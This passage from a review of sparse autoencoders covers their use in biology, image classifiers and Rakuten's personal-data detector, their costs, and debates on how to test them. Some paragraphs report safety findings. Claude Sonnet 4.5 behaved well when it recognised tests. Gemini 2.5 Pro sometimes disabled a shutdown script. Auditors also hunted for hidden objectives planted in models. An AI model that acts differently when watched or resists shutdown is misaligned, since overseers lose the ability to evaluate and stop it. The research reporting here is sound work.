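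*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Its SAE recovered known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds, and pointed to some amino acids with no known role in stability. Experts had to interpret the latents by hand, and the role of these amino acids is still a hypothesis.

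Latents that mix several concepts are harder to interpret. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) use biological annotations during training to separate the concepts, and report more interpretable latents than earlier methods produced. Like SAEmnesia, this should help most with concepts that people have already labelled.

### A virus detector in Evo 2

Evo 2, a language model for DNA announced in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on data from over 128,000 genomes (*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*). The Evo 2 researchers also trained an SAE and reported latents for several biological features, including one associated with prophages, which are viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA.

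Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested this latent independently, using a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages and scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN count the correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN count the false alarms and misses. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The measure suits prophages because they usually make up a small part of a genome. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stretches of DNA are viral. A detector that never flags anything as viral is 95% accurate, but its MCC counts as 0. One that finds 40 of the 50 and raises 10 false alarms has an MCC of 0.79.

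| Method | MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a specialised tool | 0.794 |
| PHASTER, a specialised tool | 0.786 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Evo 2's prophage latent | 0.636 |
| PhiSpy, a specialised tool | 0.585 |
| VirSorter2, a specialised tool | 0.387 |

A single latent beat two specialised tools, which is impressive because SAE training uses no prophage labels. But the latent is a rediscovery, and simpler or older methods detect prophages better. It was also unreliable, which isn't clear from its label. In some genomes it fired cleanly on prophages, while in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 may have learned too little about some bacteria, or may spread the prophage signal over several units. A probe on several latents could test the second explanation.

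The best specialised tools compare DNA with known viral genes, so they may miss viruses unlike any in their databases. A DNA model might find these viruses, but a score based on known prophages can't measure this. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also pooled the predictions of 17 models and found 305 regions outside the known prophages that at least two models had flagged. On manual review, 22 of these regions looked like real prophages, which makes them plausible hypotheses. Most of the models that produced them were ordinary classifiers.

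### Programmes in single cells

Biologists can measure which genes are active in thousands of individual cells. Models of such data compress each cell's measurements into a short vector, which an SAE can expand into latents. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) first tested this on simulated data, where the hidden causes of the measurements were known.

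The SAEs almost perfectly recovered the measured variables and the hidden variables that directly affected them, but did not recover the original causes further back. Three standard ways of splitting data into components (PCA, ICA and SVD) did about as well, so Schuster concludes that SAEs have no advantage for finding variables a researcher already knows or suspects.

According to Schuster, the advantage of SAEs is that they can find unknown variables. One of the models, multiDGD, describes each cell with only 20 numbers, so PCA can return at most 20 components from it. An SAE trained on its vectors for human bone marrow cells had 5,318 active latents. Of these, 908 were most active in a single type of cell, and some picked out small groups of cells that the original vectors didn't separate.

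One latent followed the development of red blood cells. When Schuster turned it up for immature cells, the model predicted changes in genes related to gas transport and ion balance, both of which matter for red blood cells. This is a rediscovery, and the experiment changed only the model's predictions, not real cells.

Another latent may have revealed a less obvious link, between ageing and its activity in one type of B cell, an immune cell. There, it was associated with genes linked to ageing. Ageing cells tend to have more tightly packed DNA, so Schuster checked measurements of how open the DNA was. The average was 0.033 in cells where the latent was strongly active and 0.044 in cells where it was weakly active. This second kind of measurement supports the link, but there were only 35 cells in the strongly active group, and they came from the same dataset.

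Schuster also built a program that labels latents automatically by comparing their associated genes with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. It found matches for 82% of multiDGD's latents, but the average labelled latent matched about 95 terms, too many to identify one concept. An SAE on a different model, Geneformer, produced a similar range of terms from the same cells, but when Schuster paired the two SAEs' latents by their terms, the similarity between paired latents was only 0.16. A biologist might therefore reach different hypotheses depending on the model they chose.

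### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The strongest claim of a medical discovery comes from Goodfire, working with the company Prima Mente. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DNA and on the chemical marks (methylation) that help control genes. It had then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

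In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), researchers trained a BatchTopK SAE on the last layer of Pleiades. They estimated each latent's effect on the diagnosis and found that nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

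The researchers then tested fragment length without the SAE or Pleiades. They computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. They resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 inputs selected in at least 90 of the samples. They used a logistic regression on these 11 inputs to diagnose 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, they built classifiers the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

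| Inputs | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The fragment-length classifier probably does better than guessing, but the result is consistent with anything from a very weak test to an excellent one. The intervals overlap too much to show that fragment length is a better signal than methylation. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire suggests this means the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that failed to transfer to new data would get the same score.

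Fragment length could also reflect something other than the disease, such as how a laboratory collected the blood. The new participants came from a different study, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Goodfire acknowledges the problem, calls the work an early proof of concept and says that tests in larger groups are under way. But on its *Life Sciences* page, it calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The cautious description fits the evidence better, because the finding has held up in only one small test on new people and nobody has shown a biological mechanism.

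It is also unclear whether finding the fragment-length signal required an SAE. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, so someone could have tested it for Alzheimer's without one. Goodfire's linear probes had already shown that Pleiades represented both length and methylation accurately, but they couldn't show which of these the diagnosis depended on. As with HypotheSAEs, the SAE helped by suggesting what to test, and it led the researchers to test length first.

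### Naming concepts in images

Image models are good for testing whether people can put latents into words, because anyone can look at the pictures. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) wanted to build a concept bottleneck, the kind of classifier that SHIFT competed with. In *Discover-then-Name*, they used CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

Earlier methods usually asked a language model which concepts might be relevant to a task and then tried to detect them with CLIP. The language model may suggest concepts that CLIP can't detect. Rao and colleagues reversed the order. They trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for a large collection of images, without any labels, and named each latent afterwards:

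name of latent i = the word v with the highest cos(dᵢ, T(v))

Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and T(v) is CLIP's vector for the word v, where v ranges over the 20,000 most frequent English words. This works because CLIP's vectors for images and words are directly comparable. The name comes from what the latent adds to the reconstruction rather than from examples that activate it, so no language model has to write labels.

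The last step is to train a sparse linear classifier on the latents. In one example, the classifier labeled an image a ball pit because the latents "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" were strongly active. Someone who thinks fences shouldn't count towards ball pits could set the weight linking the two to zero. The same SAE can be reused for any number of tasks, because only the classifier needs retraining.

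Rao and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and three other standard image datasets, and report that it outperformed rival methods in almost every comparison. They also asked people whether the images that most activated a latent had something in common, and whether the latent's name fitted. People found the latents significantly easier to interpret than CLIP's own neurons, which were named by an existing tool. Latents whose directions were further from any word made less sense to people.

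These results make a good case for using SAEs to build readable image classifiers, but they aren't discoveries. The method takes every name from a list of common words, so it can only identify concepts that people already have a word for. If CLIP had learned a visual pattern that nobody had named, the method would give its latent the nearest available word, and the poor match between the word and the latent would be the only clue that the pattern had no name.

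## Where are they used in products and public tools?

Most people who use SAEs are researchers. The best-documented use in a commercial service is detecting personal data at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Most other public uses have been demonstrations or free research tools.

### Golden Gate Claude

The most famous demonstration went online on 23 May 2024, two days after Anthropic published its SAE results on Claude 3 Sonnet. For 24 hours, anyone could chat with a version of the model in which Anthropic had turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

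Anthropic wanted to show what its interpretability work could do, and stressed that it had changed the model's activations without using a hidden prompt or fine-tuning. It called the model a research demonstration only. In a notice reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2024), it also told users not to expect "reasonable" responses. The demonstration showed that one latent could influence conversations on almost any subject. However, an assistant that keeps mentioning a bridge has no practical use, and Anthropic didn't compare it with one prompted to behave the same way.

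### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages to its AI agents before passing the messages on. To protect users' privacy, it had to train the detector on synthetic messages written by a language model, and the detector then had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the detector. Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the main model and processes each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. An SAE with 32,768 latents encodes each token's activation at layer 12. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then assigns each token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none.

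Goodfire compared this SAE probe with five alternatives. Two used decision trees on the raw activations (a random forest and XGBoost), and two were attention probes, one on raw activations and one on latents. The fifth was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. Goodfire mainly measured recall, because a miss would let private data through. An exact match had to mark precisely the right tokens, and a partial match had to cover at least half of them.

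On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than all the other probes, and its performance dropped less between synthetic and real text. The decision trees on raw activations transferred worst. The attention probes transferred better than the trees but worse than the SAE probe, even after extensive tuning. DeepMind found the reverse for harmful requests. However, the fine-tuned DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial ones.

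Goodfire also prompted language models to find the personal data. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe that read its activations. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe, but cost roughly 10 and 500 times as much, respectively. (Goodfire's customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the lower figure as 15.) The saving comes from using a small model, so a probe on raw activations would save about as much, as Goodfire acknowledges.

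### Did the latents make the difference?

The Rakuten result is an exception to the usual pattern, but the choice of classifier may explain part of it. A decision tree tests one value at a time, which suits latents because a single latent may respond to phone numbers. It doesn't suit raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many values. Logistic regression can weigh all the values together, and was most often the best baseline in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and reports that XGBoost worked best on raw activations, but doesn't say which data it based this on. If Goodfire used synthetic messages, it may have picked a classifier that fitted them closely but transferred badly.

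The attention probe results partly counter this objection, because those probes can also combine all the numbers and still did worse than the SAE probe. However, the attention probe that used latents also did worse than the random forest, so the latents can't explain all of the SAE probe's advantage.

Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggests several explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier tests. The detector classifies individual tokens, while earlier work classified whole prompts. Goodfire's SAE has 8 latents for each number in the activation, compared with 32 in most earlier work, and larger dictionaries may split concepts into latents too narrow to generalise.

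The language of the data may also affect how well SAE probes work. On synthetic data, they beat raw-activation probes in Japanese and in a mix of Japanese and English, but not in English alone. The SAEs also differed between these tests, so language may not explain the results. Training on both English and Japanese text may have helped Goodfire's main SAE avoid the problem with the "living room" latent, which fired on English but not on French.

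Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it had an interest in a good result, but its openness about DeBERTa makes the report more credible. There is little reason to doubt that Rakuten deployed the detector, because Rakuten staff are among the co-authors. But outsiders can't check the scores, since the real messages are private, and Goodfire doesn't say how many it tested. Goodfire also doesn't seem to regard the result as general. Myra Deng, a co-author of the Rakuten report, is one of two Goodfire employees interviewed in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. The notes for that interview list personal data among the detection tasks on which latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

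So the report is good evidence that an SAE probe can work in a real service, but weak evidence that SAE probes generally transfer better. A company with the same problem should also try fine-tuning a small model. Goodfire itself says probes are the wrong choice in some contexts. The main advantage of probes, whether or not they use SAEs, is that a company already running Llama on its messages can add more of them with almost no extra compute, while a fine-tuned detector needs further training for each new task and may get worse at the old ones.

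### The rise and retirement of Ember

Goodfire and Rakuten developed the detector on Ember, a platform that Goodfire launched in December 2024. Ember hosted Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and let programmers read and steer their latents over the internet. Its "Auto Steer" mode chose latents and strengths from a short description of the desired behaviour. Early users also included Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

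One demonstration increased the activation of a refusal latent only when the software detected a jailbreak. Limiting the edit to those cases should avoid some of the side effects that O'Brien and colleagues found. Goodfire said the edit improved resistance to jailbreaks without affecting performance, speed or cost. Another demonstration classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using three latents, including one for "business expansion". Goodfire gave no score for a linear probe on the same text.

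Goodfire has deprecated Ember's SAE demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, the page for an earlier chat demonstration. The notice doesn't say that Rakuten has stopped using its detector. Researchers can run the SAEs behind Ember on their own computers because Goodfire released them, as *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains. Goodfire also released the SAE behind Paint With Ember, an image editor it introduced in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*.

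Goodfire's newer product, Silico, lets people who build models look inside them and adjust their parameters during training, according to MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026), which covered its release on 30 April. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* says Silico began as an internal tool and costs enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month. An AI agent plans and runs the experiments, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico combines several interpretability methods, so we couldn't judge from its sales how much customers value SAEs in particular.

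### Free collections for researchers

AI companies also use SAEs in their own research. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE latents to check an explanation of the model's behaviour, and OpenAI used them to study emergent misalignment. This work can influence what a company releases, but the SAE doesn't need to run when customers use the model.

Outside these companies, most researchers rely on SAEs that someone else has trained. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, and more than 2,000 counting the versions with different L0s. Lieberum and colleagues trained them at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and in a few layers of the 27B model. Llama Scope, a 2024 collection from another group, has 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

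Google DeepMind released a larger collection in December 2025, nine months after its interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviours. The collection therefore includes transcoders and other tools for following a computation across layers. Its value for this kind of research doesn't depend on whether SAEs make good classifiers.

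Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Each model has 12 SAEs per layer, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. Selected layers have extra SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) says that researchers had used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucination, identify secrets held by a model and train safer models.

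People can explore both collections in a browser on Neuronpedia, the website that supplied AxBench's concepts. It shows examples of text that activates a latent, along with an automatic label, so users can look for a concept without downloading anything. Google's download page *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows how programmers can load an SAE with a few lines of code. For steering or studying a model's behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most people start with an SAE that has about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60.

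### Training costs

Lieberum and colleagues report that building Gemma Scope used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that it used about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to run the larger model whose outputs Gemma was trained on.

Storage is also a large expense. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and each takes up four bytes, so 8 billion tokens require

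8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

or about 100 tebibytes, for just one place in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes in total. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than computing them again. Gemma Scope 2 needed about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as the first collection.

Training a single SAE takes much less compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, processing 4,096 activations every 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours, plus the time needed to produce the activations. A company with one task may need an SAE for only one layer, but a researcher tracing a computation through a model may need SAEs for every layer.

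### Running and retraining

An SAE probe also takes more compute to run than a linear probe. The linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation for each class, while an SAE's encoder normally computes one for every latent, including those that turn out to be inactive. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe for one class takes 4,096 multiplications per token. The encoder in Rakuten's detector takes

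4,096 × 32,768 ≈ 134 million

Running all of Llama takes around 7.5 billion multiplications per token, so the encoder adds less than 2%. If the program stops at layer 12, the last layer the probe needs, the encoder adds about 5%. Most of Rakuten's computation therefore goes to running a second language model, and switching to a linear probe on the same activations would save little.

The difference matters more if a company attaches the probe to a model that is already running. A linear probe then adds almost no computation. A Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents takes about 3.8 billion multiplications per token, roughly 40% of what Gemma 2 9B itself needs. If the probe uses only 16 known latents, a program running a JumpReLU SAE can skip the others and avoid most of these multiplications, but a program running a TopK SAE can't.

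Changing the model also adds the work of retraining its SAEs. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base models' SAEs on conversations, which they say sped up training. But they trained a new collection when moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. New latents also need new labels, and anyone who had chosen latents for a filter or a steering edit has to choose again. A linear probe also needs retraining for a new model, but that takes far less compute if labelled examples are available.

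Rakuten avoids this problem because its detector always runs on Llama 3.1 8B, whichever model writes the answers. The company can replace its main model without retraining the SAE, as long as it keeps running Llama on every message.

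## What would be a fair test of their usefulness?

Researchers disagree about what a fair test would be, partly because they want SAEs for different things. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs beat simpler methods at tasks people already care about. Critics answered that such tasks leave out the best use of SAEs, which is finding things nobody thought to look for. Success at this is harder to measure than performance on a known task.

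### What Google DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues had doubts about SAEs before they compared them with anything else. Anyone who types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia will see active latents that have no clear explanation, and an average over all latents can hide how common these are. Suppose an SAE has 990 readable latents that each fire on one token in 10,000, and 10 unreadable ones that each fire on half of all tokens. The unreadable latents are only 1% of the total but produce about 98% of the activity. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a label score that weights each latent by how often it fires.

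They thought imperfect latents could still be useful, because a rough picture of a model might be enough to explain a mysterious failure or to notice that the model is only pretending to be aligned. But they argued that if SAEs were ever going to help with problems that hard, SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and that might suit SAEs, so they chose detecting harmful requests. Linear probes did better than SAEs on it.

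Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than baselines at classification, steering and unlearning, while their clearest wins were on niche tasks such as avoiding regular expressions in code. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat baselines.

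A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose SAEs would beat the baseline on half of all suitable tasks if they were a major advance, and on a tenth if they were a minor one. Someone who initially thinks the two are equally likely would put the chance of a major advance at 36% after SAEs lose on one task, and at about 9% after they lose on four. The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the four tasks as independent. If all four share a trait that puts SAEs at a disadvantage, the losses after the first add much less evidence.

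The team deprioritized fundamental research on understanding and improving SAEs for the time being and planned to work on other subjects, including reasoning models and models trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to studying them. It thought SAEs and related methods such as transcoders were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon, and it speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but it did not claim that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them.

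### From reconstruction scores to proxy tasks

In late 2025 the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that, more broadly, it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda that September, had already reported that Nanda considered this ambition "probably dead". The team now starts from "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. One such task is getting a model to reveal a goal that researchers have hidden in it.

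The post uses the team's own SAE research as a warning. For much of 2024, the team judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team came to think these measurements had taught it little, because nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would make possible. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it.

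The post's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. According to the post, SAEs did no better than ordinary steering vectors here, although SAEs were developed partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

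The team has continued to use and release SAEs. Lewis Smith and Nanda supervised the work by Jiang and colleagues on comparing collections of text. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, says that the team still gives fundamental SAE research a lower priority but hopes others will find the new collection useful. Google DeepMind (2025) suggests using it to debug unexpected behaviour and audit AI agents, tasks that are closer to discovery than to classification.

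The team did not stop improving SAEs altogether. Its new SAEs also include an improvement similar to one that Smith and colleagues had tried in the same post as their negative results. The usual L0 penalty penalizes one latent that fires on 50% of tokens as much as two that fire on 25% each. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency, which discourages latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

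### Did the task give interpretability a chance?

Sam Marks objected that the harmful-requests experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs work. Smith and colleagues' own analysis partly supports him. With thousands of training examples, both kinds of probe can avoid learning chance patterns, so an SAE probe has an advantage only if choosing a few latents favours the true signal over spurious correlations. Even an ideal SAE would have latents for both, and Smith and colleagues write that they are no longer sure that a probe using one should perform better.

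Nanda replied on X, in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments on the post. People had hoped that SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent each one crisply and break activations down completely. Nanda said his team had tested the last two hopes, and that a complete, crisp decomposition into readable concepts should have done better. He still considered SAEs promising for finding unknown concepts, but thought this was a weaker claim on its own.

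Nanda has the stronger case on completeness. If the SAE's decomposition were complete, a linear probe on its reconstructions would have matched one on the raw activations, but the probe on reconstructions did worse under new jailbreaks. Marks's objection doesn't affect this result, because the result doesn't depend on whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier. The objection does affect the evidence on crispness, which came from probes with only a few latents.

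Marks also thinks that when SAEs lose a comparison, the conclusion to draw depends on which method beat them. If an ordinary text search finds a model's hidden objective, the task didn't need interpretability. If another method of understanding the model's internals wins, that method should get the credit. He doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only to classify. In his view, the negative results should lower our opinion of interpretability in general more than of SAEs in particular. This difference matters to a research group choosing between SAEs and other interpretability methods, but not to a company that needs a filter.

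He agrees with DeepMind that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague version should be useful already. But he would test it on problems where no available data isolate the behaviour of concern. For example, a model's answers might be based on its estimate of what is true or its estimate of what the person believes. If both strategies give the same answers on all the training data, labels can't distinguish them. The SHIFT experiment, which removed gender from a profession classifier, imitated this situation by withholding biographies that broke the link between gender and profession.

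Another participant doubted that such problems would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into better data as into interpretability. The finding that deleting gendered words worked about as well as SHIFT supports this doubt. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but he does not accept that the argument for this kind of test is wrong.

### Known and unknown concepts

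Peng, Movva and colleagues propose a different explanation for the negative results in *Position*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They point out that SAEs had lost on tasks where the concept is an input, meaning that the researcher names a concept, such as basketball players or the Golden Gate Bridge, and the method has to detect or produce it. SAEs had done well on tasks where the concept is an output, as when researchers ask what makes people click on a headline. In these tasks, the concept may be familiar, but researchers can't say beforehand that it answers the question. For example, they knew what surprise was but didn't know it would predict clicks.

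One of the paper's two main examples is Anthropic's 2025 study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". By the end of the first line, latents for rabbits and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Further experiments that changed the activations confirmed this. (The study used a close relative of SAEs, which the paper counts as the same kind of method.)

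Peng and colleagues also explain why SAEs should be better suited to discovery. An unreliable latent directly harms detection and steering, but in discovery the researcher can catch its errors by testing the resulting hypothesis without the SAE, as HypotheSAEs does.

The distinction does more than sort past results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results. They were responding to the negative papers, and Peng and Movva had helped create HypotheSAEs, their other main example. The table applies the distinction to a wider range of results.

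| Task | Concept known beforehand? | Did SAEs beat the alternatives? | Fits the distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying 113 text datasets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steering in AxBench | Yes | No | Yes |
| Removing styles from generated images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing gender from a profession classifier | Yes | Level with deleting words | Partly |
| Finding personal data at Rakuten | Yes | Beat other probes, but not a fine-tuned model | Partly |
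| Explaining clicks, ratings and party | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Comparing chatbots' answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing 56 models with planted behaviours | No | No | No |
| Finding a hidden objective without the training data | No | No | No |

The successes with known concepts are a problem only for a strict version of the distinction. *Position* says SAEs may also be useful for known concepts, and cites the work on image styles. The two audits are a more serious problem because they are discovery tasks from 2026, so they test the idea on results that came after it was proposed.

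The results may differ because the audits had no measure for ranking latents. HypotheSAEs and Jiang and colleagues both had one, such as clicks or the differences between chatbots, while the AI auditor of the 56 models mainly saw which latents were strongest. *Position* describes discovery as listing concepts and then selecting those that meet some criterion. An SAE supplies the list, so it may help much less when the auditor doesn't yet have a criterion. This is only a guess from a few studies.

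An SAE that helps someone find an unknown concept may also be useful only once for that concept. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the researchers who studied how models recognise names found the relevant latents by chance while using SAEs to study hallucinations. After that, anyone could have studied the same distinction without an SAE. This would reduce an SAE's value to a company that runs the same filter every day, but not to a researcher who keeps asking new questions.

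Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people will think the most important problems involve known concepts. Someone who wants to block requests about bioweapons, for example, knows what to look for. They could accept the distinction and still agree with DeepMind that SAEs don't deserve so much of the field's attention.

### How to score a discovery

The simplest way to test how well methods discover things is to hide a behaviour in a model and see which methods find it, as researchers did in the auditing games. The researchers then know the right answer, but planted behaviours may differ from ones that arise by accident. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks for a stronger justification when a project relies on specially modified models. The scoring rule also matters. In the test with 56 models, a run succeeded if any of ten guesses was right, so nine wrong guesses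 carried no penalty, even though someone would have to investigate all ten in a real audit.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores what it calls controlled rediscovery. It trains SAEs on images without telling them which objects the images contain, then tests whether single latents match those objects. One of its measures is

R = 1 − L / L₀

where L is the loss of a classifier that uses one latent and L₀ is the loss of one that knows only how common the object is. A useless latent scores 0 and a perfect one 1. Another measure, coverage, is the share of objects for which at least one latent is a good enough detector.

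The paper compares SAEs with k-means, a standard clustering method, and with PCA and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which split activations into components. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation was a strong competitor and found both people and toilets. K-means and PCA also scored well on the standard measures of dictionary learning, but the paper reports that the SAE's concepts looked more consistent, so part of its case for SAEs depends on visual inspection.

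This kind of test uses the hidden labels to pick the best latent for each object, so it measures whether the dictionary contains a concept. It can't show whether a person without those labels would notice that latent among thousands of others. A stricter test would give people a fixed number of latents to read and count how many of the hidden concepts they could name.

When nobody knows the answer, a discovery has to yield a prediction that holds on new data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises against stating that prediction only in interpretability terms. For example, a latent might affect the model's output, and the examples that activate it most might suggest that it represents being tested. According to the post, this is weaker evidence than showing that a vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

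The post describes a project on reasoning models that passed a test of this kind. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When (2025)* used a small SAE to cluster the sentences in a model's reasoning into types, with the number of latents setting the number of types. The researchers suspected that training a model to reason mainly teaches it when to use skills it already has, such as going back to correct a mistake. They tested this by having the original model write the answers while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. But according to the DeepMind team, the researchers first noticed the pattern by comparing the two models' predictions token by token, so the discovery may not have needed an SAE.

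A confirmed finding can still be trivial, as when a hypothesis about restaurant reviews nearly restates the star rating. Human raters can help identify such findings. *Position* reports that raters found hypotheses from HypotheSAEs more helpful than those from other methods.

A fair test should also compare costs, including the cost of checking hypotheses, which can change the ranking. On the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs cost about 9 cents per significant finding, compared with 2 cents for the topic model BERTopic. If someone paid $60 an hour spent ten minutes checking each of the 20 hypotheses from each method, that would add $200 to both totals. HypotheSAEs would then cost about $13 per finding and BERTopic about $20, because more of the SAE's hypotheses were significant. A full comparison would also include the cost of training the SAE.

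A fair test of an SAE would give a person or an AI agent without the SAE the same number of hours to read the model's outputs and try prompts. These methods can be enough to explain and fix a problem without looking at the model's activations. For example, DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished its tasks. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the team changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

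### Better SAEs or other tools

Some researchers think the reaction against SAEs has gone too far. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, argues that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. He admits that they explain only about 80% of the variance in activations and didn't help his own research. He also writes that DeepMind's team stopped working on SAEs and moved to probes, which overstates the team's decision. As ideas for future work, he suggests letting an SAE use earlier tokens to choose its latents, or replacing the assumption that every concept is a single direction.

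Garriga-Alonso also points out that an incomplete SAE can still be useful for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Researchers add whatever the SAE did not reconstruct as a separate error term. If this term contributes a lot to the answer, they know the latents have missed something important.

Anthropic is still developing new kinds of SAE, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work on "turn-averaged" SAEs. Others have moved to different tools. Lee Sharkey's group now tries to break down a model's weights instead of its activations, for theoretical reasons about how models represent concepts. In the discussion with Marks, one participant compared SAEs to clustering and thought they could still suggest hypotheses, but wasn't sure SAEs did this better than methods that don't need access to a model's internals or a large investment in training.

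Some people object to judging research by its current usefulness. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their work would lead to, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the focus on measurable results is a mistake. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a task in mind, but thinks too many already do. It also points out that a task can measure understanding directly by requiring a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong. The objection is a reason not to abandon SAEs after a few failed tests. But it applies equally to every other line of basic research, so it doesn't show that SAEs deserve more effort than the alternatives.
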